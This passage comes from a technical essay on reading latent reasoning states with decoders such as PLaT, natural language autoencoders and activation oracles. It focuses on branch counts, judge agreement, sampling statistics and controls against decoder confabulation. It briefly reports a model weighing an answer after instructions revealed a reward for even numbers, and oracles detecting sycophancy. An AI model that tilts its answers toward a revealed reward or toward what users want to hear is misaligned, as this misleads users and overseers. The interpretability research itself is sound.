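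The gain from naming both candidates shrinks quickly as one becomes weaker. With weights of 0.95 and 0.31 instead of an equal mixture, naming only 180 already gives a reward of −0.10, so adding 40 gains much less. Real hidden states also represent the topic, the format and much else, which take up space in the description, leaving less room for the strategies. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the states, and a second strategy could easily be in the part they left unexplained.

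One example comes close to a report of two options in the same state. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, after instructions that revealed a reward for even ones. The NLA described the model as weighing odd and even responses without having settled on either. But these are two possible answers, not two ways of calculating the same answer. Both possibilities were also in the prompt, so a summary of the prompt could have mentioned them. In another example, Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, and the description offered several possible next lines, all about a rabbit. These are more like different wordings of one idea than rival strategies.

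A description can be good for reconstructing a state without being a good account of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev independently developed a similar method, whose texts could be used to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better at determining those states' properties. In the company problem, a description might identify the state perfectly by mentioning 600 employees and two percentages, without including anything about how the model is solving the problem.

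Using an NLA on Coconut or CODI would probably require new training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an NLA works well on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on. But learning to reason in latent states changes a model much more than light fine-tuning does, and the NLAs described here were trained on states from ordinary text.

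### What the training targets leave out

The table compares the decoders by what they receive, what they learn to produce and what form the readout takes.

| Method | Input | Training target | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Hidden state in a prompt template | None | Free text |
| LatentQA | Hidden states and a question | Answer known from the model's instructions | An answer |
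| Activation oracles | Hidden states and a question | Known answers, yes-or-no labels, nearby text | An answer or a passage |
| NLA | One hidden state | The state itself | A description |
| PLaT | Averaged latent state | One segment of the reference solution | An equation, a fragment or the final answer |
| SIM-CoT | One latent state | One step of the reference solution | An equation |

None of these methods trained a decoder on states that contained two strategies and required it to output both. Adding more reference solutions to PLaT's training data wouldn't fix this, because the Decoder would learn which solutions a problem allows, and its target would be the same whether the state contained all of them or only one.

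Better examples would come from states whose contents researchers already know. For graphs, researchers could use states from the transformer that Zhu and colleagues constructed by hand. In the five-node example, the first latent state contains A, B and C in equal amounts, so a decoder should name all three. For arithmetic, researchers could take the hidden states from two written solutions to the company problem, one after "180" and one after "40", and average them. The average might not resemble a state that a model would compute, but it would show whether the decoder can report both numbers when a state contains both. The two original states are just as useful, because if the decoder also reports a second strategy for those, that strategy probably comes from the decoder rather than the state.

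## Counting distinct strategies among sampled readouts

The February version of *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* supports its claim about strategies with a problem about monthly downloads. The second month has 180 downloads, and the third has 30% fewer. When Wang and colleagues sampled the Decoder several times from one state, it wrote 180 × 0.7, 30/100 and 180 − 30/100 × 180. They interpreted these as three strategies in superposition.

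The arithmetic suggests a simpler reading:

$$180 \times 0.7 = 126, \qquad 180 - \tfrac{30}{100} \times 180 = 180 - 54 = 126$$

The first and third readouts start from the same two numbers and give the same result. One keeps 70% of the downloads and the other subtracts 30% of them. The second readout is only a fragment, and it could be the start of the subtraction. The three readouts may therefore be one strategy written in three ways. They could also count as two strategies, since only the subtraction calculates 54 as an intermediate step. The paper gives no rule for deciding.

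The greedy readouts of this problem went wrong at the third month, while some of the sampled readouts were right. Wang and colleagues inferred that the state had preserved the correct path. But a decoder that makes occasional mistakes would also produce both right and wrong samples, even if the state held only one strategy.

The later revision drops the example. In its new case study, the readouts differ between −10 and 10. Wang and colleagues now say this does not establish latent superposition, and they describe the variety as a distribution over the Decoder's readouts.

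### Counting branches across a test set

One example can't show how common such variety is, so both versions also report branch counts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the latent states for a question and keep them fixed.
2. Sample the Decoder $n$ times from each state at a chosen temperature.
3. Merge the readouts that count as the same.
4. Have a judge decide which of the remaining readouts are valid, then average over states and questions.

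In the February version, Wang and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.9. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, merged equations with the same meaning and judged whether they were valid. PLaT had about one more branch than written reasoning throughout, but it started with fewer valid branches and ended with at least as many.

The revision uses all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, again with ten samples each, but merges two readouts only if their text is identical. On average, a state produced 4.648 distinct segments, and the judge accepted 4.347 of them. At the end of the reasoning, the count was 3.50, compared with 1.93 for written reasoning.

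The figure of 4.648 is close to an upper bound on the number of strategies in those ten samples, and the true number could be much lower. Exact matching counts "180*0.7" and "180*.7" as two branches. It also counts two segments of the same equation as different branches if they begin at different points, which can easily happen when a segment holds at most eight tokens.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. A written solution continues from the question and its own earlier steps, which make the next step easier to predict. PLaT's Decoder receives only one vector, so some of its extra branches may come from uncertainty about which step comes next.

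### Who decides what is valid

Under the February judge's lenient rules, a step passed if it met any one of several conditions, such as being arithmetically correct, and the judge was instructed to prefer "valid" when in doubt. In the company problem, "600 − 30 = 570" would meet the arithmetic condition, although it subtracts a percentage from a number of people.

The revision's judge is also given the readouts before and after the segment. It accepts a truncated segment if the visible part is plausible and any complete equations in it are correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this test is weaker than checking whether a whole reasoning step is correct.

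They had a person review 200 of the judge's decisions, with the judge's labels in view:

| Reviewer's label | Judge: valid | Judge: invalid | Judge: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 170 | 9 | 2 |
| Invalid | 5 | 14 | 0 |

The two agreed on 184 items, or 92.0%. That sounds high, but the reviewer called 181 of the 200 valid, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two labellers with the same overall rates would reach by chance:

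$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.920 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} = 0.59$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge had accepted 5 of the 19 segments that the reviewer rejected. The reviewer saw the judge's labels, which probably made agreement more likely.

The February version reports 95.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.87 for a similar check. In all ten disagreements, the judge accepted a step that the reviewer rejected, so that version's valid counts are probably too high. In the revision, the judge errs in both directions, and the errors may partly cancel out in an average.

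### Different text, same strategy

Even if we could judge perfectly whether each readout is valid, we could still mistake different wordings for different strategies. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to competition mathematics problems used the same approach. They compared these judgments with two standard measures of textual difference, one based on shared word pairs and the other on embeddings of the whole text. Small changes, such as rewriting $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$, made solutions with the same approach score as further apart than solutions with different approaches.

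They also tested the share of unique equations in a set of solutions, the measure most like an exact-text branch count. Like the other measures, it usually distinguished one approach from two but was much worse at distinguishing two from three.

Sampled solutions can become more varied in wording even as the number of strategies falls. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct solutions that were worded differently from one another. The average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to about 1.6, a drop similar to the one they found when they rewarded correctness alone. Textual variety still grew between two checkpoints, and 80.6% of that growth came from solutions that used the same approach.

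People can group solutions by strategy, though they don't always agree on the groups. The annotators gave the same label to 80% of the pairs. A GPT-5.2 judge matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs and differed on only two of the 64 where the annotators had agreed. Early versions of the judge were too quick to separate solutions over notation or an extra checking step, so Lee and colleagues told it to merge doubtful cases. Counting by exact text does the opposite, treating every doubtful case as a new branch.

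In *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two AI models matched 924 generated solutions to lists of known strategies. The models gave the same strategy label in 85.4% of cases, and people settled the disagreements. Applying this method to latent readouts would be harder, because those solutions were complete, while a readout may be half an equation.

### How samples and temperature change the count

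Suppose a state has several possible readouts, and readout $i$ has probability $p_i$. The chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected number of distinct readouts is

$$\mathbb{E}[K_n] = \sum_i \bigl(1 - (1-p_i)^n\bigr)$$

If four readouts have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first is almost certain to appear in ten samples and each of the others has a 65% chance, so the expected number of distinct readouts is about 2.95. If the four readouts differ in a single token choice, the temperature changes their probabilities as described in the first section. The table gives the expected count for the same state under nine settings.

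| Samples | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 2.95 | 3.57 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 3.64 | 3.94 |

The count ranges from just over one to almost four, even though the state and the Decoder stay the same. Merging readouts that describe the same strategy affects the count just as much. If two of the rare readouts only reword the common one, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and ten samples at temperature 1 contain an expected 1.65 distinct strategies, compared with 2.95 distinct readouts.

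A small sample can also miss strategies. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) studied this for answers grouped by meaning, using a simple model in which the second most common group is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five or more groups, ten samples miss at least one on average. Repeated sampling also uncovered more strategies when Yang and colleagues ran four models three times on 20 problems, with the total number of different strategies rising from 144 to 167 and then to 177.

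One correction estimates the total number of groups from the number seen only once:

$$\hat{K} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups observed and $f_1$ is the number that appeared once. If ten samples contain seven copies of one readout and one copy each of three others, the estimate is 4 × 10/7, or 5.7. In the example above the true number was four, so a single state gives only a rough estimate. The formula also fails if all ten readouts differ. Applying it to exact text would estimate the number of unseen wordings.

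A small sample can't be used to count the rarest strategies. Two strategies with a probability of 1% each add 0.19 to the expected number of distinct strategies in ten samples, and twenty strategies with a probability of 0.1% each add 0.20. Ecologists have the same difficulty with rare species. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) explains that the expected number of observed species depends on the rare species' total abundance, not on how that total is divided among them.

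Comparisons between models are safer when the sample sizes are equal. Ecologists adjust for unequal samples by rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller sample would have contained. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that larger text samples had more varied vocabulary, and that rarefaction greatly weakened this relationship. Lee and colleagues used up to 64 correct solutions per problem to calculate the expected number of approaches in a sample of 16. For PLaT, researchers could do the same with the valid readouts of each state, so that a model with more invalid readouts wouldn't get a lower count for that reason alone.

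### First-token entropy

Entropy can measure variety without sampling or a judge. Wang and colleagues calculate the entropy of the Decoder's probabilities for the first token of a readout. If the four readouts in the example start with different tokens, this entropy is 0.94 nats at temperature 1.

In the February version, PLaT's entropy stayed above that of written reasoning and CODI for most of the reasoning process, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a superposition of possible texts. For the revision, they measured PLaT again on all the GSM8K test questions but reused the old results for the other methods. Those results came from different kinds of distribution, with written reasoning measured from the probabilities of the tokens it generated, and Coconut and CODI from latent states projected onto the vocabulary. The revision therefore presents the curves as a descriptive reference,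 not a matched comparison.

In the download problem, the first token doesn't reliably identify the strategy. "180*0.7" and "180-30/100*180" are different strategies, but both start with 180, so a Decoder that wrote only these two would have a first-token entropy of zero. "180*30/100" and "30/100*180" are the same multiplication, but they start with different tokens and would raise the entropy. In the revision, a segment can also start in the middle of an equation, where the first token may be an operator or part of a number.

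### What Pass@k adds

Pass@k measures whether any of the readouts lead to a correct answer, which branch counts don't show. It is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among $k$ samples. The table gives the revision's results, in percent, on GSM8K for the Llama model with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@64 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 49.96 | 86.62 | 90.45 | 93.18 |
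| Coconut | 27.52 | 49.28 | 53.68 | 58.07 |
| CODI | 54.55 | 69.11 | 71.08 | 72.37 |
| PLaT | 36.20 | 68.73 | 75.28 | 80.59 |

With one sample, PLaT is 18 points behind CODI. With 128 samples, it is 8 points ahead, though this lead shrinks to 1.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. Written reasoning beats PLaT at both sample counts, so the result doesn't show that reasoning in vectors is better than reasoning in words.

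Pass@k measures coverage, meaning whether at least one of the $k$ samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^k$. A question that the model gets right only 2% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of counting as solved at $k=128$. Benefiting from this in practice would require a way to pick out the correct answer.

A model can give many different answers without using many strategies. A model that always followed the same strategy but often made arithmetic mistakes could have a low Pass@1 and a high Pass@128. Answers to grade-school math problems are also often small whole numbers, so some of the 128 samples may be right by luck.

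Because PLaT's Decoder writes the answer without seeing its earlier equations, a sample may contain the percentage strategy's first equation and a correct final answer even if the equation did not lead to the answer. PLaT's Pass@128 mainly reflects how much the Decoder's answers vary at the last states, and it provides little evidence about the intermediate states where rival strategies would have to be.

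Lee and colleagues held the number of samples constant and showed that using different strategies can improve Pass@k. For a 3-billion-parameter model, Pass@16 was 81.7% when all 16 solutions followed one approach and 86.2% when they were spread over four. But increasing the samples from 4 to 16 with a single approach had a larger effect, raising the score from 67.2% to 81.7%. We therefore can't tell from a high Pass@k alone how many strategies produced it.

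### When two readouts count as two strategies

The definitions that work for competition problems are too broad for grade-school arithmetic. Lee and colleagues count two approaches as different if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Yang and colleagues require a different decisive step and ignore differences in algebraic manipulation or the order of calculation. By either standard, the two solutions to the company problem would probably count as one approach.

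Only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems passed Lee and colleagues' filter for having at least three approaches, perhaps partly because the filter also removes problems with short solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, by contrast, found a median of five valid solutions. This large gap comes mostly from what each group counts as a different solution.

A criterion for latent readouts should therefore follow the quantities that a solution calculates and uses later. Two readouts of the same state count as two strategies if they meet four conditions:

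1. Each readout shows what it calculates and from which numbers.
2. Each can be continued to a correct solution.
3. Exchanging one for the other would leave a later step without a number it needs.
4. No solution needs both, unless it does some of the work twice.

The table applies these conditions to the examples so far.

| Readouts | Strategies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 180 × 0.7 = 126 and 180 − 30/100 × 180 = 126 | One | Both pass the same 126 to the next step |
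| 30/100 and 180 × 0.7 = 126 | Undecided | The fragment doesn't show what it will calculate |
| 600 × 30/100 = 180 and 600 × 10/100 = 60 | One | The same solution needs both numbers |
| 600 × 30/100 = 180 and 30 + 10 = 40 | Two | They need different next steps, and no solution needs both |

The third row is easy to miss. If a Decoder sometimes starts with the promotions and sometimes with the bonuses, it will produce two valid equations with different results, and we would count two branches whether we grouped the readouts by exact text or by meaning. The order matters only where one number depends on another.

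Checking the second condition takes extra work because PLaT's later readouts may belong to a different strategy. Lee and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when checking proposed approaches. They had a small model try each approach eight times and kept those that led to a correct answer at least once. Researchers could test a decoded equation the same way, by giving it to a separate solver as the first step.

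The number of strategies in the download problem depends on how much counts as one step. If every operation is a step, the solution that subtracts passes 54 to a later step and the one that multiplies by 0.7 doesn't, so they count as two strategies. Almost any problem with a percentage decrease would then have at least two strategies, and finding both in the readouts would be unremarkable. Counting each whole equation as a step is stricter, but it would merge the two company solutions if a decoder wrote each on one line. Researchers need to choose the step size before they look at the readouts, and split longer expressions to match it.

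## Telling the model's content from the decoder's own

Suppose a decoder receives one latent state from the company problem and, over twenty samples, writes both "600 × 30/100 = 180" and "30 + 10 = 40". These count as two strategies, but the model may have worked out only one of them, or neither. The decoder could have supplied the rest itself:

- It may have learned typical solutions. If its training data contains many problems with two percentages of the same total, it only has to recognise from the state that this is another one.
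- It may do the arithmetic. A state that contains just 600, 30% and 10% gives a decoder everything it needs to write either equation.
- It may fill a gap. If the state shows that the model is multiplying 600 by some percentage, but not which one, the decoder will probably still write an equation with all its numbers in place.

A latent state is computed from the question, so a strong enough decoder could always use it to derive strategies that the model never formed. To test for this, researchers have to change the decoder or its input and compare the readouts, because more samples from the same decoder would have the same problem.

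### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons for Patchscopes, which needs no training, and for the trained LatentQA decoder. The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The hidden states came from Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, and a copy of each model decoded its hidden states.

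Their first experiment used a benchmark from earlier papers on these decoders. The target model reads a short text that mentions, say, the United States, and the decoder must name the country's currency. In other tasks, it must name the company that makes a product or the sport an athlete plays. A response counts as correct if the answer appears in its first 20 tokens. The baseline is the same language model given the text and the question but no hidden states. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks.

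| Model | Patchscopes (%) | LatentQA decoder (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 64 | 64 |
| Ministral 8B | 27 | 61 | 68 |

With Llama, the LatentQA decoder beat the baseline by 7 and 8 points on the two tasks about athletes. The hidden states may have helped there, or the decoder may have benefited from being trained to give short answers. On average, though, it did no better than a model that had only read the text. A good score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of privileged information, though the decoder may still have used the hidden states.

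In the second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a decoder could recover the text from the hidden states. They trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from hidden states at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer questions from the reconstruction. With states from every position, average accuracy was again 64%. With a single state, the reconstructions were much worse, but the best version still averaged 31%. Patchscopes averaged 38% with 32 attempts at each answer, and about 10% with one attempt from the same layer.

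The single-state result is the relevant one for latent reasoning because a decoder such as PLaT's receives one vector. One vector can evidently carry enough information about a text for another model to answer some questions about it, so a decoder could get the numbers 600, 30% and 10% from the state and work out the solution itself.

### Facts that only one of the models has learned

The later experiments separate what the target has learned from what the decoder has learned. Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country, a sport, a favourite food and three other attributes. They trained the target, but not the decoder, on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. The target then read a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder had to name that person's country from the target's hidden states.

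The data came in three versions. In the first, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the facts are shuffled, so he is a skier from France. In the third, both names and facts are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. With Llama, the LatentQA decoder gave the right country for 72% of the people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third.

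The decoder seems to have guessed from the names. When it read the states of the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. A decoder of latent states could make the same kind of error by writing the usual solution to a problem when the model is using an unusual one.

The zero in the third version is not conclusive. The target could recall most of the made-up facts when prompted for them, but it may not retrieve a person's country while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna". If it didn't, the state didn't contain the answer, so no decoder could have found it there.

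The reverse experiment doesn't have this weakness. Li and colleagues trained the decoder, but not the target, on made-up facts, so a decoder that only translated the target's states would score zero. The table compares the decoder's average accuracy over the six attributes in this experiment with its accuracy when both models, or only the target, had learned such facts. The last row comes from the smaller dataset of 72 people.

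| Who had learned the facts | LatentQA decoder (%) | Patchscopes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 24 | 35 |
| Only the decoder | 27 | 37 |
| Only the target | 0 | 0 |

The decoders did about equally well whether or not the target had learned anything. Each attribute in the first two rows had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of these scores. The decoders drew those guesses from their own lists of values, but their output presented them as readings of the target's state.

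Decoders can report some things they have not learned themselves. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues recovered secret words that were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training on that model. But those were ordinary words, whereas "Veloria" was new to the decoder. The equations in grade-school problems are also familiar to decoders, so the main danger in decoding strategies is that a decoder will report ones the model's hidden state doesn't hold.

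### Invented details in newer decoders

Activation oracles have drawn the same criticism. Jakkli and colleagues argued in March 2026 that the oracles invent details, give answers too vague to check, and may succeed just by reconstructing the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which Karvonen co-wrote, is partly a reply.

The paper disputes a finding by Jakkli and colleagues that oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the paper, oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "no" whatever the question, which gives an accuracy of 50% on this task. But their score for "yes" still carried information, because it was higher for a randomly chosen sycophantic case than for a randomly chosen non-sycophantic case 83% of the time. If we asked an oracle whether the model is adding the percentages in the company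 problem, a "no" would mean little. We would have to compare the score for "yes" with its value for states from other problems.

The reply mostly agrees with the critics about invented details. Successive changes in the new training recipe raise a combined score for avoiding them from 68.8% to 84.6%, but the paper still describes hallucination as frequent. The problem shrinks as the oracle reads more positions. When an oracle had to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from one position and 2.10 from fifty, and it needed about twenty to match a language model that had read only the text. Coconut and CODI supply only six latent states.

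In a more direct test, described in a footnote, the researchers trained a model on the same tasks but gave it the text instead of the hidden states. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this test only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They also say the result would be hard to interpret because the text-only model is a copy of the target and can compute the same hidden states for itself.

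The recommended remedy for invented details is to sample ten answers and keep an answer only if the samples agree on it. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least 80% agreement raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

That filter is unsuitable for finding several strategies because it discards the variation between samples that would be evidence for them. Suppose both the employee strategy and the percentage strategy are in the state, and an oracle names the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. At least eight of ten samples would agree only 18% of the time, and in those cases the filter would report just one strategy.

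Scoring a list of candidates avoids this problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how far to trust an oracle, again with secret words. When the possible answers were known in advance, scoring each one directly gave the highest accuracy on all four oracles and best separated right answers from wrong ones. For the company problem, the list could contain the opening equation of each strategy and some decoys, such as 600 ÷ 30 = 20. If both real openings scored far above the decoys, that would be better evidence than two openings in a handful of samples. It still wouldn't show whether the scores came from the state or from the decoder's training.

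Descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) contain even more invented content. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split each description into claims and check these against the text the target model had processed. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims.

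The same descriptions were informative enough that another model, given only the description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. An informative description can still get details wrong. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that a real name was coming, but the names it gave were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A description of a latent state could likewise be right that the model is calculating a share of the employees but wrong about every number.

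Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce such inventions, but found it didn't. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. The reward depends only on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the state, so training rewards a false detail that helps as much as a true one. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, Flow-NLA, which limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in useful information.

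These percentages probably exaggerate the problem for our purpose, because the check compares a description with the text and not with the model's computation. If an NLA correctly described a model's plan to work with the remaining 60% of the employees, the check could mark this as unsupported because the question doesn't mention it.

### Controls for a claim about two strategies

A claim that a decoder has found two strategies in a state should survive five controls:

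1. Train the same kind of decoder on the question without the state. It counts against the claim if this decoder names the same strategies for the same problems.
2. Give the decoder a state from another question. The claim is in trouble if the mix of strategies stays the same.
3. Train the decoder to produce random labels. If it learns these almost as well as the real strategies, its success on the strategies is weak evidence about the state.
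4. Train a decoder on the states of an untrained model, whose weights are random. Such a model hasn't learned any strategies, so a decoder that still writes both is supplying them.
5. Train several decoders separately on the same states. If they disagree about which strategies a state contains, at least some of them are wrong.

The first control is strict, for the reason in the footnote on text-only training. A decoder that is a copy of the model can redo the model's work from the question alone, so it may match the original decoder even if the state does contain both strategies. A tie therefore wouldn't prove or refute the claim. A small decoder that can't solve word problems from the text makes the comparison more useful. If it writes 180 and 40 when given the state but not when given only the question, the model has probably done some of the work of solving the problem.

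The second control is more informative if the other question has almost the same facts but allows only one of the strategies. The decoders of PLaT and SIM-CoT don't see the question, so a state from a problem about crabs should make them write equations with that problem's numbers, which would show only that the numbers come from the state. Suppose instead that 200 of the 600 employees are managers, 30% of all employees got a promotion, 10% of the managers got a bonus, and nobody got both. The answer is now 600 − 180 − 20 = 400, and adding the percentages no longer works. If the decoder still writes "30 + 10 = 40" as often as before, it is responding to the two percentages and not to a strategy. The test should include only problems that the model answers correctly, because a model that wrongly added the percentages would have 40 in its state as part of its own strategy.

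Lek and colleagues used similar near misses to test NLAs. A reader answered a question, such as who lent a book to whom, from either the description of the right text or the description of a closely related text with a different answer. The right description made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as likely (a gain of 1.2 to 2.4 nats). So NLAs convey details of the particular text, even though they also invent details.

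An even better test would keep the question the same and change only the state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* includes such a test, in which the oracle reads the states of identical tokens that followed different text. Li and colleagues suggest using cases where the target and the decoder would answer the same input differently, then checking whether the target's states change the decoder's answer. To test for strategies, researchers could train two copies of a latent reasoning model, one on solutions that count employees and the other on solutions that add percentages. Both copies would read the same question and should answer 360, so any difference between their readouts must come from the states. A decoder that reported both strategies for both copies would fail the test.

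The third control comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which dealt with classifiers that label words, for example by part of speech. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A classifier can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

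$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

To apply this to strategies, researchers could randomly assign a label, A or B, to each percentage that occurs in the problems and train the decoder to output that label from the state. Suppose a large decoder identifies the model's strategy 90% of the time and the random label 85% of the time. The difference, its selectivity, is only 5 points, so the decoder could probably have learned almost any rule that links the facts in the state to an output. A simpler decoder that scores 80% and 52% on the same tasks has a selectivity of 28 points, so its accuracy is better evidence about the state, despite being lower.

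Selectivity measures what a decoder can learn during its training on the states, but decoders such as PLaT's start from a pretrained language model and already have abilities that selectivity doesn't measure. A decoder that was bad at memorising random labels could still work out 600 × 30/100, so high selectivity can't replace the question-only control.

States from an untrained model are also an imperfect comparison, because random weights may make the facts hard to decode. A model with ordinary pretraining but no training in latent reasoning would be a stricter test, since its states should contain the facts in a usable form. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, vocabulary projection passed a similar test, recovering almost no intermediate results from a GPT-2 that had not been trained on the arithmetic task. A trained decoder might recover many more from the same states, which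 would be a reason to distrust it.

Two decoders trained on the same reference solutions will share habits that can make them agree whatever the hidden state contains. Their agreement is evidence about the state only if it exceeds the agreement between two decoders that see only the question. Decoders from different model families would be more independent, but they may be too inaccurate. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's states, its accuracy was between 0% and 20% on the six tasks, compared with 41% to 84% for Llama reading its own.

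Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that decoders agree either. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed the states about equally well, but their descriptions differed in plausibility. If descriptions of the same states can differ in this way, one decoder's description needs to be checked independently.

### One Planner, two Decoders

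The February version of *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* includes an unplanned version of the fifth control. It used reinforcement learning to change only PLaT's Decoder, and the same latent states then gave slightly higher greedy accuracy but a lower Pass@128.

Variety in the readouts therefore doesn't directly measure how many strategies a state holds. The new Decoder may have learned to prefer one strategy even though the state still held both in superposition. Its training rewarded correct answers, so it would tend to concentrate probability on whichever readouts led to them.

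Candidate scoring could test this reply. Suppose the first Decoder gives the employee and percentage openings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Ten samples from the second would often contain only one strategy. But if both Decoders ranked these two openings far above the decoys, and did the same for the right pair on other problems, they would agree about the candidates and differ only in how strongly they preferred one. This agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained Decoders, because the second Decoder started as a copy of the first. The later revision doesn't provide independent Decoders either, since its repeated runs resample a fixed model without retraining it.

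The revision varies what the Decoder receives. The table gives Pass@1 before the slash and Pass@128 after it, in percent, for the Llama model of about a billion parameters. GSM-Hard has larger numbers than GSM8K, SVAMP varies the wording of simple problems, and MultiArith problems combine several operations.

| Dataset | Current latent vector | With earlier vectors | With earlier vectors and question |
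|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.2 / 80.6 | 38.5 / 78.9 | 31.6 / 80.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 8.3 / 19.8 | 8.5 / 19.7 | 7.1 / 19.9 |
| SVAMP | 43.0 / 74.5 | 45.7 / 73.5 | 33.6 / 71.2 |
| MultiArith | 84.6 / 98.7 | 93.1 / 99.2 | 60.9 / 96.3 |

Adding the question to the earlier vectors lowers Pass@1 on every dataset, and by about 32 points on MultiArith. This is mild evidence that the Decoder doesn't solve the problems by itself, because if it could, the question should have helped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a Decoder that gets the facts from the latent vector already has most of what the question would add.

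These runs can't replace the question-only control, because every version of the Decoder also received latent vectors. They also don't isolate the Decoder's contribution as freezing the Planner did, because the Planner and the Decoder trained together each time, so the latent vectors changed along with the Decoder's input. It would be more informative to train one Decoder on the question alone and another on the frozen Planner's states from a different starting point. Neither should take much compute for a model of this size.

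One can reasonably object that PLaT's Decoder is part of the model, not an outside observer. An activation oracle is separate from the model it reads, but PLaT can't answer a question without its Decoder. If the Decoder does some of the arithmetic, PLaT does that arithmetic, and there is no separate model whose content the Decoder could misreport.

This is right for the final answer, because the Decoder's text is the system's answer. If the same last state yields −10 in one sample and 10 in another, PLaT can give either answer.

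The objection is much weaker for the intermediate states, because PLaT never feeds the decoded text back into the Planner. In the company problem, the Decoder could write "30 + 10 = 40" from the second state while the Planner went on to compute the answer from 180 and 60. The readout wouldn't affect the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A written solution is different, because the model reads each equation before it writes the next one.

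Counting the Decoder as part of the model also changes the claim, because the variety in the readouts would then belong to the Planner and Decoder together. The claim would be that PLaT can produce several solutions when sampled repeatedly, which any language model that writes out its reasoning can also do. To show that a single latent state holds several strategies, we would still have to separate what the state contributes from what the Decoder contributes.

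## Measuring whether alternatives stay open as the model computes

Even if a state passes the controls in the previous section, it may hold its second strategy only briefly. In the company problem, a model could have both 180 and 40 in its first latent state but only 180 from the second state on. It would then have settled on one strategy early, much as a model does when it writes out its reasoning. Researchers therefore track the candidates through the computation and look for commitment, the point after which the model follows only one of them. The model's training strongly affects when commitment occurs and whether the model held more than one candidate in the first place.

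### Following candidates through layers and steps

A candidate can disappear between layers or between positions. Within one position, the hidden state changes from layer to layer, so a mixture that enters the first layer may be gone by the last. Across positions, a candidate may drop out from one latent state to the next. In both cases, researchers usually apply vocabulary projection and then measure either the entropy of the whole distribution or the probabilities of particular candidates.

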